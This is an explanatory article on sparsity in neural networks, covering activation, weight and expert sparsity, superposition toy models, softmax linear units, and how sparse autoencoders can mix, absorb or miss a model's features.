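# Sparsity in neural networks: interpretability, efficiency and the loss of accuracy

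## What does it mean for a neural network to be sparse?

A neural network is a large arithmetic function that takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and puts out another list, such as a probability for every word that might come next in a sentence. Most networks are dense, meaning that nearly every number inside them is nonzero and takes part in every calculation. A network is sparse when most of those numbers are zero, or could be set to zero without much harm. There are several kinds of numbers in a network, though, and people often apply results about one kind to another where they don't hold.

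Researchers want sparsity for two reasons. If only a few parts of a network matter, a person trying to work out how it reaches its answers has less to examine. A computer can also skip any multiplication by zero, so a sparse network should run faster. But removing parts of a network eventually makes it less accurate. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, reports that as sparsity increases, accuracy usually stays roughly level over a long range, sometimes after a slight rise, and then falls quickly. That leaves the questions of whether sparse networks are actually easier to understand, whether they actually run faster, and how accuracy changes near the point where it starts to fall quickly.

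### Weights, activations and the feedforward layer

Weights are the strengths of a network's connections. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they vary from one input to the next. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function. Without that function, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear transformation, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos et al., 2025) explains.

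Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward layer (FFN or MLP), which processes each token separately. Both layers add their output to the residual stream. Most work on activation sparsity concerns the feedforward layers because they make up most of the model. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that they account for over two-thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models.

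The original transformer's feedforward layer had two weight matrices with an activation function between them. Recent models have mostly converged on a gated design with three. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use its most common variant, SwiGLU. The formula is

FFN(x) = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

where σ is the activation function and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, give names to the four vectors involved. The sizes below are those of Llama-3.1-8B.

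- The *input* x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, 4,096 numbers long.
- The *gate* vector is σ(W_g x), with 14,336 numbers.
- The *up-projection* vector is W_u x, also with 14,336 numbers.
- The *intermediate* vector is the entry-by-entry product of the gate and up-projection vectors. The down-projection matrix W_d turns it back into 4,096 numbers.

Each matrix therefore holds about 59 million weights, and the model has 32 such layers, which makes 5.6 billion of its 8 billion weights.

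Here, a neuron is one entry of the intermediate vector. The layer multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's column of W_d and adds up the results to get its output. If a neuron is zero for a given token, it contributes nothing to the output, so the computer does not need to read its column from memory. If the zero is in the gate vector, the computer can also skip the matching row of W_u, because the neuron will be zero regardless of the up-projection's value.

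### Activation, weight and expert sparsity

Activation sparsity means that most units in a layer have zero or negligible activations on a given input. The set of active units changes from token to token.

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's connection strengths, or weights, are zero for every input. A network can be made sparse by pruning, which removes weights after training, or by constraining the weights from the start of training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the second approach at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

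Expert sparsity occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the feedforward layer with many separate feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the router picks 6 of 128 experts for each token, and 2 shared experts process every token. Each token uses 3.2 billion of the model's 31.6 billion parameters. The larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses 55 billion of 550 billion. Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as "weight-dense" because the weight matrices inside each expert are not sparse.

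A figure like "90% sparse" means very little unless the reader knows what is sparse. A network with 90% of its weights at zero needs much less memory in principle, although recording the positions of the nonzero weights takes up some of the saving. A network with 90% of its activations at zero still needs all its weights available, because the next token may use different ones. The same is true of Nemotron 3 Ultra, although 90% of its parameters are unused on any one token.

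A model can also combine several kinds of sparsity. OpenAI's weight-sparse models also have mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, and Szatkowski and colleagues found about as much activation sparsity inside its experts as in dense models.

### Fixed and changing patterns

Hoefler and colleagues distinguish "model" sparsity, where the pattern of zeros is part of the network, from "ephemeral" sparsity, which exists only while the network processes one example. Weight sparsity is model sparsity, while activation and expert sparsity are ephemeral because they change with the input. A fixed pattern gives researchers a single wiring diagram to study and lets engineers arrange the computation around it in advance. With a changing pattern, the system has to determine which units are zero for each token before it can skip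 any computation.

The average share of active units doesn't show whether the same units are active each time. If 3% of a layer's units are active on average, the same 3% might be active on every input and the rest dead, in which case the rest could be deleted. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, checked for this in the first layer of T5, a Google language model, over about 410,000 tokens and found no dead neurons. About 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than 10% of the tokens, but 99% fired on more than 1% of them.

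### Exact zeros and negligible values

That study is also the standard reference for how exact zeros arise. T5 used the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns every negative number into exactly zero. Before training, about half the units had nonzero outputs, as expected with random weights. After training, only about 3% did in T5-Base, and 6.3% in a vision transformer modified to use ReLU. Nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros. Li and colleagues also trained on random labels, random images and an unlimited supply of fresh data, and sparsity appeared in every case. They tentatively attributed it to the dynamics of training, which seems reasonable, though their theoretical argument covers only a simplified model at the start of training.

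Most later models replaced ReLU with smoother functions, mainly SiLU and GELU. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) treats all of these as one family, x · s(βx), where s is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 comes close to GELU, and as β grows the function approaches ReLU. SiLU shrinks negative inputs without setting them to zero, turning −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03. The share of exact zeros going into the down-projection was 97% in OPT 6.7B, which uses ReLU, but 1% in Falcon 7B (GELU) and 0% in Llama 7B (SiLU).

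Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the switch to smoother functions was worth it. Cetin and colleagues describe the gains as minor but consistent. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch with each function and saw almost no difference in quality. Some recent models still produce exact zeros because they use squared ReLU, which also sends negative inputs to zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of feedforward activations are zero in one of them, Nemotron-H-8B.

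A SiLU or GELU model needs a different measure, functional sparsity, which is the share of activations that could be set to zero before performance suffers. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues call the removal of exact zeros "lossless" and the removal of small values "lossy". Removing an exact zero leaves the output unchanged, but removing a small value introduces a small error, and these errors can add up across thousands of neurons in each of dozens of layers.

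Functional sparsity also depends on which vector one measures. Szatkowski and colleagues define critical sparsity as the largest share of a vector that can be removed while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 52% for the intermediate vector but only 28% for the gate vector.

### Rules for choosing what to remove

Three rules are in common use. All of them keep large entries and drop small ones, but they differ in how many they keep.

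A *magnitude threshold* zeroes every entry whose absolute value is at or below a cutoff t. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) choose t ahead of time by running ordinary text through the model and finding the absolute value below which the desired share of activations falls. *Top-k* keeps the k largest entries. *Top-p* keeps the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the vector's total.

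Take the vector (0.4, −2.2, 0.9, 4.0, −0.2, 1.1, −0.7, 0.5), whose absolute values sum to 10.

| Rule | Entries kept | Sparsity | Share of total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 4.0, −2.2 | 75% | 62% |
| Threshold, t = 1.0 | 4.0, −2.2, 1.1 | 62.5% | 73% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 4.0, −2.2, 1.1, 0.9 | 50% | 82% |

With other settings, the rules could have kept the same entries of this vector, but they can still differ on the next token's vector. If every number is halved, the threshold keeps two entries instead of three, while top-k and top-p keep the same positions as before. If all eight entries are instead close to 1.25, again summing to 10, the threshold keeps all of them and top-p keeps seven, while top-k still keeps two and discards about three-quarters of the total.

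How much this matters in practice is less clear. Szatkowski and colleagues got very similar accuracy curves from top-k and top-p on the smallest model of each family they tested. A relative threshold, which keeps entries above a set fraction of the largest entry, did worse in some settings. They preferred top-p mainly because the same values of p can be used for models of different sizes.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all three rules share a weakness, because a small activation can still matter a great deal if the weights it multiplies are large. They found that judging activations by their magnitude works well enough anyway.

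The same rules apply to the other kinds of sparsity. Gao and colleagues in effect use top-k on weights, and a router typically uses top-k on its scores for the experts.

Training can also push activations towards zero, so that removing them harms the model less. This is usually done with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute activations to the quantity that training minimises. With ReLU and a mild L1 penalty, Cetin and colleagues reached over 99% exact zeros with a negligible effect on performance. In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) take a SiLU model partway through training and replace SiLU with a function that equals it for positive inputs and is zero for negative ones. They then add the penalty and reach 90% zeros.

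### Loss, perplexity, ablation and circuits

Loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, measures how far a model's outputs are from the right ones. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the average of this loss over a text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. When Liu and colleagues zeroed half of the activations in Llama-3 8B, perplexity rose from 5.87 to 6.67, and when they zeroed 65%, it rose to 9.06. Other studies report accuracy on question sets instead, and the two measures need not change together.

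Ablation tests what a particular unit does by replacing its activation with a fixed value and observing what changes. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over some body of text. Zero ablation is simpler but can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses mean ablation.

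A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

faithfulness = (score of circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

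If the full model favours "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the fully ablated model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also run the reverse test, in which they ablate only the circuit. If the circuit is complete, this should bring the score close to zero.

A faithful circuit can still be hard to understand. Finding one that includes half the network teaches us little, and even a small circuit helps only if a person can interpret its individual units. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that neurons are interpretable in this way. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

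## Why would sparsity make a network easier to interpret?

There are three reasons to expect a sparse network to be easier to interpret. If few units are active, there is less to explain. If a unit rarely fires, it can have a narrow meaning. If a unit has few connections, it is easier to describe what made it fire and what it then did. These reasons concern different kinds of sparsity, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

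### The argument and its assumptions

A feedforward layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. If all of them are active on a token, a full account of the layer's output has 14,336 terms. If only 3% are active, as in T5, the account has about 430. The shorter account helps only if the inactive neurons contribute nothing, which is true for exact zeros and roughly true for small values. It also helps much less if each of the 430 neurons responds to many unrelated things.

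A neuron that fires rarely can have a narrow meaning, though rare firing doesn't guarantee one. A neuron that fires on half of all tokens can't be specific to legal citations, because legal citations don't make up half of ordinary text. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand could be specific to them, but it could also respond to ten unrelated things that each appear in one token in ten thousand.

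Having few active neurons at a time also doesn't guarantee that each neuron fires rarely. Neuroscientists call the first property population sparseness and the second lifetime sparseness. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, notes that the two are surprisingly poorly correlated for some ways of encoding images. In T5, few neurons are active at a time and most fire rarely.

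Weight sparsity may make a network easier to interpret by limiting each neuron's connections. In an ordinary model, each neuron reads from and writes to thousands of entries of the residual stream. In the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, each neuron can use only a few, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many entries. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) fitted a sparse final layer and left the rest of the network unchanged, so that each decision depended on far fewer features. They still needed separate tools to find out what each feature responded to.

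To understand a network's weights, we generally need to know what its activations represent. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the program's variables. We learn little from a line of code that adds one variable to another until we know what the variables stand for. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, says that sparse weights make relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse, but it cites studies of pruned networks and of sparse attention that found no improvement in the interpretability of individual neurons. How much sparse weights help therefore depends heavily on whether single neurons have clear meanings.

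### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons don't seem to respond to just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic.

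The superposition hypothesis explains neurons that respond to several unrelated features as a form of compression. A layer with n neurons has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore give a very large number of features their own directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

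Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to test this at Anthropic, an AI company. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

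x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the squared error of each feature multiplied by that feature's importance, I:

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

S is the feature sparsity. Importance represents how much a real network would gain from getting that feature right.

A network with two dimensions for five features stored more of them as they became sparser. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

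### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example, there are two equally important features but h is a single number. The network could use W = [1, 0], which keeps the first feature and drops the second, or W = [1, −1], which stores both in h = x₁ − x₂. With W = [1, −1] and the biases at zero, the network reconstructs the features as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Features (x₁, x₂) | Shared h | Shared reconstruction | Shared error | Error if x₂ is dropped |
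|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

When only one feature is present, the shared version reconstructs it perfectly, because the sign of h shows which feature it is and the ReLU sets the other feature's negative signal to zero. When both are present, they partly cancel, and each reconstruction is wrong by the size of the smaller feature. The total squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller feature.

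Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. Averaged over all inputs, the error is p/3 if the network drops the second feature and p²/3 if the two share. At p = 0.1, sharing cuts the error from about 0.033 to 0.0033. At p = 1 the two errors are equal, but a bias then makes dropping the better option, because the network can always guess 0.5 for the missing feature, which reduces the error to 1/12.

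Whether sharing helps also depends on the features' importance. Sharing damages the first feature to preserve the second, so if the second is only a tenth as important, sharing with zero biases helps only when p is below about 0.18.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances and found that the best arrangement changed abruptly. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case with two features and no biases and found that some of the changes are gradual. McGrath and researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later studied a similar toy model and also found that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks weights, changes the amount of superposition.

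I think these results are strong evidence that superposition can happen, but much weaker evidence about large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* is also cautious about generalizing to large models, although it notes that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata disputes even the early evidence from image models and attributes those models' polysemantic neurons to ordinary, mostly fixable faults.

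### Rare features and rarely active neurons

In the toy model, "sparsity" means that features are rare in the data, and this kind of sparsity encourages superposition. In a larger version, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all were highly polysemantic.

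Researchers who propose sparsity as a way to make networks easier to interpret mean that few neurons should be active at once. This differs from the sparsity of features, which is how rarely each feature is present. Features can become sparser while neurons become less sparse, if more features share each neuron. If two independent features are each present 10% of the time and both activate the same neuron, that neuron is active 19% of the time. With 100 independent features, each present 1% of the time, it is active 63% of the time.

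Penalising activity might help because sharing neurons between features reduces the number of neurons needed but doesn't reduce activity much. If a network had unlimited neurons and were penalised only for the active ones, it could split a shared neuron into several dedicated ones without increasing the penalty much, because usually only one of them would fire. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that an L1 penalty on h's activations removed superposition but raised the loss. With a fixed number of neurons, a network without superposition has to drop its less important features. That could significantly hurt the performance of a language model, which can draw on facts about people who appear in fewer than one token in a million.

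### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had already tried to train language models with clearer neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual GELU activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. Multiplying each value by its share therefore suppresses weakly active neurons when others are strongly active. A feature that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, becoming about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but a feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

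On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Following the SoLU with LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size, removed this penalty. The resulting models, with up to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary ones, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 pieces of text on which it fired strongly. They rated it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

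| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models looks real, although LayerNorm without SoLU produced about half of it in the one model where the researchers tested it. In the 64-layer model, the difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

The bigger problem is that the researchers rated neurons by their strongest activations, and a neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to many others when it fires weakly. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the metric, especially for models whose design favours clean strong activations.

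They also worried that LayerNorm had reintroduced superposition. SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm scales it up again if no stronger feature is present. The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the model received them afterwards. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. This check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that SoLU may have made some features easier to see while hiding others.

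Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm could restore them. This is some evidence that models benefit from superposition, but it is circumstantial because LayerNorm can also improve training for other reasons.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Limiting activity more strictly does not always make each neuron represent a single feature. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removes superposition, because a feature can no longer be a combination of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

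They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each time, exactly one of four equally common features (A, B, C or D) is present, and the correct next token is different for each.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. The other three-quarters of the time, it has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

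The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it conveys more information about the next token. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for features in a trained model. Their argument depends on the usual loss for predicting tokens and may not hold for squared error, but it does show that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. They can also become polysemantic by chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random starting weights made neurons polysemantic even though the network had enough capacity.

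In practice, Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped their weight-sparse models, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. Weight sparsity also let the models keep more units active without their features becoming polysemantic, so it may provide some of the benefit that people usually expect from activation sparsity.

### Would clear, sparse units be enough?

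Even if every active unit had a clear meaning, the connections between them could still be dense. If 32 features are active going into a layer and 32 coming out, there are up to 1,024 effects to explain on that token alone. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measure how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes, and train for most of those effects to be close to zero. Their autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest features for each token, so the training needs no separate penalty on active features. Some connections may also be by-products of overlapping features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

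How strongly a feature is active can also carry information. In a model that Gao and colleagues studied, one entry of the residual stream grows with the depth of nested lists in Python code. The model treats small and large values of this entry differently, so knowing when it is active isn't enough to explain it. Sparsity leaves fewer values to explain, but each may need more than an on-or-off description. *Toward Transparent AI* cites evidence that a single direction can even correspond to unrelated concepts at different magnitudes.

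The same network activity can have several sparse descriptions. For example, 16 images that combine four shapes with four colours can be described using 16 features, such as "red triangle", with one active per image, or using four shape features and four colour features, with two active per image. Both descriptions are accurate and easy to understand. Minimising the number of active features favours the first, even if the network handles shape and colour separately. With real models, the choice can depend on chance. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) cites two studies in which the same kind of sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, recovered very different concepts.

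## Does pushing for sparse features find the features a model really uses?

The most common tool for undoing superposition in a trained model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each of the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The model stays unchanged. Researchers hope that if a few features are enough to rebuild an activation, they are probably the ones the model uses, but this has held up only partly.

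### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the vector of activations at one layer for one token. The encoder turns x into a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder turns a back into an approximation of x, called x̂:

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Researchers often call the entries of the vector a *latents*, to distinguish them from the model's true features, which the latents are supposed to match. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for a layer of Gemma-2-2B whose vectors have 2,304 entries, and allowed 80 to 320 latents to be active per token.

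Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The penalty is either L0, the number of active latents, or L1, the sum of their values. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs control sparsity through σ instead. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch, and JumpReLU zeroes any latent that falls below its own learned threshold.

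To interpret a latent, a person or a language model reads the text that activates it most. Sparsity makes this practical. *Language Defaults Before Content*, a 2026 study of how multilingual models settle on a language, notes that only hundreds of the 10,000 to 100,000 latents need checking.

### How the sparsity setting changes the best dictionary

Suppose a model has two true features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Most tokens contain neither. Of the rest, half contain both, a quarter contain only A and a quarter only B. One dictionary has the true directions, and another has the mixed directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the smallest squared error possible with each dictionary when at most one latent is active and when at most two are, with no negative activations.

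| Token contains | True, one latent | Mixed, one latent | True, two latents | Mixed, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Only B | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |

The true dictionary does better when two latents can be active at once. When only one can be active, the true dictionary leaves out one feature whenever both are present, so the mixed dictionary does better even though neither of its latents stands for a single feature. A penalty of λ per active latent has the same effect. The true dictionary has the lower total loss when λ is below 0.4, and the mixed dictionary has the lower total loss when λ is slightly above it.

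Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in trained autoencoders. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average and random correlations between them. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features together, but its error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 at the same L0. In a smaller test with five features, they started from the true dictionary and set L0 slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and training still moved the autoencoder away from the true features.

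Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error. If L0 is too low, this method leads them to reject the correct dictionary.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the dictionary's directions overlap, because directions that mix features overlap more. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The latents also did best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they may well be too sparse.

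The figure of 200 is rough, though. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range, and at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. There may be no single correct value. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma-2-2B's latents for the first letters of words were cleanest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer.

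### Feature splitting and absorption

A latent for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if each new latent is easy to identify. In one Gemma autoencoder, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with uppercase "L".

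Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Whenever the word "short" appears, the feature "starts with S" is also present. A dictionary with a separate direction for each needs two active latents to represent "short". If the "short" latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent is enough, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so any preference for fewer active latents favours the one with the combined direction.

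Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

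They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in sparser and wider autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents absorb a feature together or the main latent fires weakly. Absorption matters for safety monitoring because a latent that appears to detect deception could miss some kinds of deception, and people couldn't discover this from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly.

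### Readable latents without learned features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting models. A language model then described each of 100 latents from every autoencoder and used each description to predict where that latent would fire.

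The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially for the larger models. In a control where a trained model received random noise in place of each token's usual vector, the scores fell to near chance. One suggested explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given concept appears rarely, and a random network preserves much of this structure. If so, a latent can have a clear meaning without reflecting anything the network learned.

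The latents did differ in other ways. In later layers, latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that latents reflect learned computation, not that latents from trained models are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features when their size and L0 are both correct. They generated 100-entry vectors from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active in each vector, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. They tested four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which uses nested dictionaries. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but TopK recovered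 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible in principle.

A correct L0 is therefore not enough. The main experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* used perpendicular features, and fewer of them than dimensions. But these 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions, which is much closer to the situation autoencoders are meant for.

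Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with parts of them held at or near random values. In the most successful version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
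| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This constraint still leaves room for a good deal of learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Even so, the standard measures barely distinguish fully trained dictionaries from heavily constrained ones, which is a serious problem for those measures. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on autoencoders.

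### Is a sparser autoencoder easier to interpret?

Sparse autoencoder latents seem to separate concepts better than a model's own units. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with the individual entries of Gemma-2-2B's hidden vectors. It scored how distinct each unit's activations were for different concepts, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation).

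| Concepts | Model's own units | 16,000 latents, L0 of 116 | 65,000 latents, L0 of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The larger autoencoder was also sparser, so the table can't show whether size or sparsity helped. The score may also favour latents that rarely fire, because any unit whose activations all fall under one concept automatically scores 1.

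Fereidouni and colleagues' experiments on removing concepts give a better test, because they include two sparsity levels at each width. The researchers weakened activations according to how likely they were to come from the target concept, then measured how much more the model's accuracy fell on that concept than on others. Across five datasets and two widths, the *less* sparse autoencoder was more selective in seven of ten comparisons. The sparser one raised the model's perplexity less in eight of ten. These results don't clearly show that more sparsity gives better control, although it may do less damage to the rest of the model.

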